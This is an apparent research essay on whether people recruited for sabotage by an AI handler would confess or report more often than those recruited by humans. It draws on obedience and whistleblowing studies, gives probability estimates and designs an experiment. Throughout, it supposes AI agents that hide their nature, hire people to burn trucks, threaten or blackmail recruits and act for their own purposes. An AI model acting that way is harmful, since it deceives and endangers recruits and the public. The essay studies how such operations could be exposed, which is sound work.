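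The closest experiment on reporting also found no difference between AIs and humans. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026) showed 300 observers instructions that people had given to a human or an AI assistant. Some instructions favoured profit over accuracy, which could cost a charity money. Observers could pay to flag an instruction, and the charity then received the gain. They flagged worse instructions more often, but whether the assistant was a human or an AI made no difference to their flagging.

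This experiment still differs considerably from a recruit's situation. A person gave the orders in every case and the AI only received them, so the observers were always reporting a human. The observers had also done nothing wrong themselves.

### Why refusal is a poor guide to reporting

*To defy or not to defy* (2012) describes an experiment in which participants could obey, refuse or report. At a university in Amsterdam, a stern experimenter told 149 students, one at a time, about a fictitious study of sensory deprivation, which he said had made earlier participants panic and hallucinate. He asked each student to write an enthusiastic statement persuading friends to take part, without mentioning the dangers. In the next room, the students found a mailbox and forms for reporting him anonymously to a research committee.

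Of the 149 students, 123 wrote the statement and 26 refused. Five of the 26 who refused (19%) reported the experimenter, as did nine of the 123 who complied (7%). Most people who thought the request was wrong enough to refuse still didn't report it, even though they would have lost only a few minutes by doing so.

If learning that the handler is an AI made ten more people in every hundred refuse, and they then reported as often as the students who refused, each one's chance of reporting would rise from 7% to 19%. That would produce roughly one extra report per hundred people. Ten more refusals per hundred is already a fairly large effect, since the gap in obedience that SWPS University reports was 12 percentage points.

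Confessing to the police is also much harder than putting a form in a mailbox. The nine students who complied and then reported most resemble recruits, but they didn't have to give their names or admit anything. A recruit who did the same would be sending an anonymous tip about his handler, not turning himself in.

People predicted their own behaviour unreliably here too. When the researchers described the situation to another 138 students, 64.5% said they would report the experimenter, compared with the 9.4% of participants who did so in the real experiment.

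### Why more recruits might report

Not feeling loyal to an AI probably gives recruits little extra reason to report, unless they thought the handler was a friend or girlfriend. Researchers have linked loyalty and concern for others to people's decisions about whistleblowing, and Chicago Booth Review reports that people tend to underestimate how much both matter. A recruit who would have protected a human handler might therefore be willing to betray an AI. But a recruit who keeps quiet out of loyalty is more likely to be protecting a friend who took the job with him, and that friend still goes to prison if the handler is an AI.

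Alarm at the sponsor could be much more important, depending on what the recruit learns. If Russian intelligence uses an AI to write its messages, a recruit who learns this finds out only how the service saves on staff, and many recruits seem to have worked for Russia knowingly. Learning that an AI wants trucks burned for its own purposes would be very different, and would frighten some people who would not be troubled by Russia's use of AI. No experiment has tested this, but such fear is the best reason to think that the effect could be larger than the studies of obedience suggest.

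An AI employer doesn't seem to alarm people by itself. RentAHuman, a site that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people, reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). This is weak evidence about recruits, because registering involves no commitment, the site is open about its purpose, and the listed jobs, such as taking a photograph or tasting a food product, sound harmless. A recruit who learned that the handler was an AI would also be learning about a lie and a crime.

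Shame might also be weaker, because a recruit could tell himself that a machine built to imitate people fools almost everyone. But his family may laugh at him for falling in love with a chatbot, and some people will find that worse than falling for a human swindler. Xu and colleagues measured worry about being judged by a supervisor, not by family, so their study doesn't settle the question.

Finally, a recruit may doubt that a machine can hurt him. This would remove one reason for silence, but it could also remove a reason to report. Josh, the British job seeker, called the police only after a threat. If he had thought it was an empty threat from a program, he might have blocked the account and gone back to looking for work. The doubt could also be a mistake, because an AI that can hire someone to burn a truck can hire someone to beat up a recruit. No one has tested which of these reactions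 would be most common.

### Why fewer might

A recruit may expect the police to laugh at him if he says that an AI hired him. Recruitment by Russian officers over Telegram is a familiar crime in 2026, but a recruit who blames an AI may sound like a liar or a crank. This fear is untested but seems plausible, and it is probably easier to fix than most. The recruit doesn't have to prove what his handler was. He can show investigators the messages and payments and let them work it out, but he needs to know that this is enough. Wide publicity for one real case would also help.

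Attachment is a problem mainly in long, friendly conversations. In the WhatsApp experiment by Gressel and colleagues, one volunteer came to think of the AI as a friend within a week. People can also stay attached to a chatbot they know is a chatbot. Many users of Replika, a companion app, grieved in 2023 when its maker changed how it behaved. No one has studied whether such feelings would stop someone from reporting a crime. Most recruits exchange practical messages about places and money, so attachment probably affects few of them.

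Some recruits may believe that an AI sees everything, including what they type and where they take their phone. The evidence leans slightly against this belief often stopping recruits from reporting. In the experiment in which the supervisor evaluated everything participants did and said, the human's advice still had more influence than the algorithm's. But a handler might blackmail a recruit with his search history, which a company manager can't do. A recruit who fears surveillance can leave his phone at home and walk into a police station, but he would have to be calm enough to think of that, and he would be leaving his best evidence behind.

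Uncertainty about the law could also discourage reports. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI agents can commit physical crimes through the people they hire, and that agency law might treat both the AI and the worker as agents, with tasks passing down a chain of command. That leaves a recruit unsure whether the law would hold him responsible for the crime or treat him as someone the AI used to commit it.

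Espionage and treason laws, and their leniency clauses, usually apply only when a foreign state or its intelligence service is involved. If an AI acted for no state, a recruit who set a fire would probably face an ordinary arson charge. He would avoid the heaviest penalties, but he might also lose the special terms offered to spies who come forward. This would mainly affect recruits who ask a lawyer before deciding whether to report.

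A small rise in the self-report rate seems more likely than a fall. If 10% of recruits who learn about a human sponsor turn themselves in, perhaps 8% to 15% would do so after learning that the handler is an AI. This range is a guess, and it assumes that the AI works for a state or a criminal group. The rate could be much higher if recruits learned that an AI was acting on its own.

### What a higher rate would change

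Even a large effect on those who learn the truth would be small across all recruits. Suppose 10% of recruits discover in time that the handler is an AI, the top of the range suggested earlier for a well-concealed AI handler. If the self-report rate among them rises from 40% to 60%, the share of all recruits who report rises from 4% to 6%. The 40% and 60% rates are invented, and even 40% is probably too high.

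For a sponsor with many recruits, one report may be enough to cause trouble. If each recruit independently has a probability p of reporting, then with n recruits:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 25 recruits, the chance that at least one reports is 64% at the lower rate of 4% (1 − 0.96²⁵) and 79% at the higher rate of 6% (1 − 0.94²⁵).

| Recruits who learn in time | Self-report rate | Share of all recruits who report | Chance that at least one of 25 reports |
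|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 22% |
| 10% | 15% | 1.5% | 31% |
| 10% | 40% | 4% | 64% |
| 10% | 60% | 6% | 79% |
| 20% | 40% | 8% | 88% |

In the last row, the share of recruits who learn the truth doubles and the self-report rate stays at 40%. Doubling that share produces more reports than raising the rate from 40% to 60%, and publicity about AI handlers might achieve it.

The calculation assumes that the recruits decide independently, which is doubtful. One AI may tell all 25 the same story, so a flaw could expose the AI to many of them at once, while a good story could fool everyone. A news report would also reach several recruits at once, and friends who took the job together will often make the same choice to quit, confess or keep quiet.

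Suppose that in half of these operations the AI is so well hidden that no recruit ever finds out, while in the other half 20% do. The average is still 10%. At a self-report rate of 40%, the chance of at least one report is then 44% (half of 88%), not 64%. Raising the rate to 60% increases that chance only to 48%, because somebody was already likely to report in the operations where recruits learn the truth, and no recruit learns it in the rest. The higher rate still raises the expected number of reports from 1 to 1.5, but most of the extra reports come from operations that somebody else would have reported anyway.

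Recruits can also influence one another in ways that are harder to quantify. One who is thinking of going to the police may first warn the others, who then delete their messages. An AI that notices one recruit has gone silent could cut contact with the rest within minutes, before any of them has learned enough to report.

### An experiment that could measure the effect

Researchers can't ethically recruit people for sabotage, but they could recreate the choice of whether to report with small sums of money. They could hire adults for a week of paid online work, such as checking receipts for donations to a charity. Participants would know their coordinator only by a first name in a chat. The researchers would explain in the consent form that the study concerns conduct at work, that they are withholding some details until the end, and that anyone can leave at any time with full pay.

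On the third day, the coordinator would offer each participant £10 to leave out some receipts, which would apparently cost the charity money. Those who accepted would have something to confess. (The researchers would pay the charity in full afterwards.) The next day, an integrity office would tell every participant that the offer broke the rules. It would also tell each of them, at random, one of three things about the coordinator:

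- It was a person whom a client had told to cut costs.
- It was an AI that a client had told to cut costs.
- It was an AI that had come up with the offer by itself.

The coordinator would send the same messages in every group, so that only the discovery differed. The first two statements could be true, because either a person or an AI could send the messages. The third would be true only if the researchers gave a model a cost target in advance and it proposed such an offer. If it didn't, they would have to use a false statement and correct it at the end. Studies in this field can keep deception to a minimum. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) avoided cover stories altogether by having pairs of volunteers take turns giving each other real, mildly painful shocks on an experimenter's orders.

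Participants could then confess to the integrity office under their own name, report the coordinator anonymously, quit or carry on. Only a confession would count as a self-report. To make silence attractive, as it usually is, the office would tell participants that confessing would lose them £5 of their £10, while keeping quiet would carry a 30% chance of an audit that takes all of it. Keeping quiet would lose them £3 on average, so people who confess would need a reason other than money. At the end, everyone would receive the full £10.

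By the usual statistical standards, the study would need about 100 people who accepted the offer in each group to detect a rise in the self-report rate from 40% to 60%. To detect a rise from 10% to 15%, which is more realistic, it would need about 700. If four in five people accept, as in the Amsterdam experiment, that means hiring almost 900 for each group, or more than 2,600 in total.

The Amsterdam study is also a good model for protecting participants. Its researchers ran eight pilot tests with 92 students before the main study to check that people found the procedure believable and morally acceptable. Afterwards they explained the deception to each participant, took care that nobody felt bad about having obeyed, and asked for consent again. In an experiment about confession, the researchers should also destroy any record of who took the £10.

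A participant who risks £5 isn't afraid of prison, a handler's threats or his neighbours, so the level of reporting would be a poor guide to how real recruits behave. The difference between the groups would be more useful. If people confessed equally often in all three, it would be hard to argue that an AI handler is repellent enough to send people to the police. If only the third group confessed more, the sponsor would matter rather than the handler. But participants won't react to an AI that skims a charity's receipts as they might to one that orders bombings, so the experiment could miss much of the alarm that would make a real recruit report.
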